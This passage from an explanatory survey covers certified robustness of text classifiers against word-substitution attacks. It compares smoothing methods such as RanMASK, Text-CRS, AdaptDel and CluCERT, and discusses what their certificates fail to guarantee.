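Trying every possible masked copy would take too long, so smoothing methods estimate the vote from a sample and use the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the observed share. If the classifier labels 80 of 100 sampled copies correctly, the true share is at least about 72%, with 95% confidence. In the 40-word example, that certifies only two changed words. If the classifier labels 4,000 of 5,000 copies correctly, the lower end is about 79%, which is enough to certify three.

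RanMASK uses 1,000 copies of a text to choose a label and 5,000 to certify that label at 95% confidence. *Text-CRS*, a later method, uses 100,000 copies per text at 99.9% confidence, which would take 100 seconds on a machine that classifies 1,000 copies a second. Because smoothing relies on random samples, its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, unlike those from interval bounds.

### Certificates for other kinds of change

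*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing from synonym swaps to reordering, inserting and deleting words, using a different kind of random noise for each. For a 12-layer BERT model on news items, the best certified accuracy was 92.8% for swaps, 95.6% for reordering, 93.6% for insertions and 94.6% for deletions. The ordinary model's clean accuracy was 93.7%. The certified figures for reordering and deletions are higher than this, possibly because they come from a sample of only 500 texts.

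These percentages have no stated minimum for how much change a certificate must cover. When Zhang and colleagues required certificates to cover larger changes, certified accuracy declined, then dropped abruptly to zero. The limit for insertions is also hard to relate to actual words, because it is a distance between word vectors. At a distance of 2, the BERT model could withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbours and about 11% of those drawn from its nearest 50.

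Zhang and colleagues claim an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on texts altered by five attacks, 64 points above SAFER. But SAFER certifies only synonym swaps, which only one of the five attacks, TextFooler, uses, so they count it as zero on the other four. On texts altered by TextFooler, their method averaged 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that certificates stated as distances between vectors typically don't cover a given number of edits to the text. Their method certifies a number of insertions, deletions and replacements, even though it makes its copies of a text only by deleting words at random. This works because texts of different lengths can be shortened to the same copy. For example, deleting "very" from "a very good film" leaves "a good film". AdaptDel adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text, since long texts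 can usually lose more words and keep their label.

Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. Allowing about five more word replacements would account for the whole increase, because with 50,000 possible words and 200 positions, each additional replacement multiplies the number of versions by up to ten million.

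*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to large language models, which is possible because smoothing needs only their answers. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. CluCERT then makes copies with random synonyms, groups them by meaning, and counts votes only within the largest group. Its certificate covers changes to the shortened text, but not changes to the full text that could make the language model keep different words. It may also not account for discarding the other groups, since an altered text might have a different largest group.

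| Method | Changes covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | Swaps from a fixed list | None; every word may change |
| SAFER | Swaps from a synonym table | None in the main tests |
| RanMASK | Any replacement or misspelling | Number of words |
| Text-CRS | Swaps, reordering, insertions, deletions | Different measure for each kind |
| AdaptDel | Insertions, deletions, replacements | Number of edits |
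| CluCERT | Replacements | Number of words in the shortened text |

Researchers have also carried the masking argument over to ranking systems, in *RobustMask* (2025). *S-GBT* (2026) returns to certificates for word substitution.

### What a certificate leaves out

For a text $x$, a set of permitted versions $A(x)$ and a classifier $f$, a certificate establishes that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x).$$

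This guarantee doesn't cover whether the classifier's label is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled texts as successes, but a system in use has no correct labels to check against. If a spam filter mistakes a message for ordinary mail, it may also certify that every permitted rewording will get through. Jia and colleagues' certified network mislabelled about 19% of film reviews even without an attack.

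A certificate based only on the number of changed words can also cover changes that reverse a text's meaning. If RanMASK certifies the positive label of "The film is good" against any one-word change, the label must stay positive when "good" becomes "bad". Such a certificate may therefore guarantee a mistake on short reviews. This matters less for news topics, because many words in a story indicate the same topic.

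The same problem prevents guarantees based on edit counts from covering full paraphrases. It takes ten word edits to turn "The film is funny, warm and clever" into "You'll laugh, and you'll leave the cinema feeling both charmed and impressed", but only three to turn it into "The film is dull, cold and stupid". A certificate that covered all ten-word edits would therefore require the classifier to call the hostile review positive too. Covering the paraphrase but not the hostile review would require a precise definition of which texts share a meaning, and none of these methods has one.

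### The attacker's dictionary

Like region-based training, most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym set. Li et al. and Zeng et al. object that attackers can use synonyms that aren't on the defender's list.

However, the defender's list of substitutes doesn't have to match the attacker's exactly, because a certificate for a broad list also holds against every attacker whose substitutes all appear on it. Unlike attack tests, the certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy against these attackers. If certified accuracy is 74.2%, at least 74.2% of the test texts will still be labelled correctly, whichever search method the attacker uses.

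The guarantee no longer applies once an attacker uses one word from outside the list. If 90% of an attacker's candidates are on the list and the attacker picks five at random, all five will be on it only 59% of the time. A real attacker would look for words that aren't on the list. When Li and colleagues withheld the attacker's synonym set from every defence, RanMASK, which needs no such set, did best among the certified defences. Broadening the list forces the classifier to treat more words as equivalent, including some that aren't.

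RanMASK doesn't need the list, but attackers can change more words than it certifies. Its published median guarantee for news covers five changed words, while Li and colleagues' limits allow an attacker to change 13 words in a typical item. In Zeng and colleagues' own tests with averaged logits, TextFooler reduced RanMASK's accuracy on news from 89.1% to 42.7%. An undefended model's accuracy fell to 15.8%.
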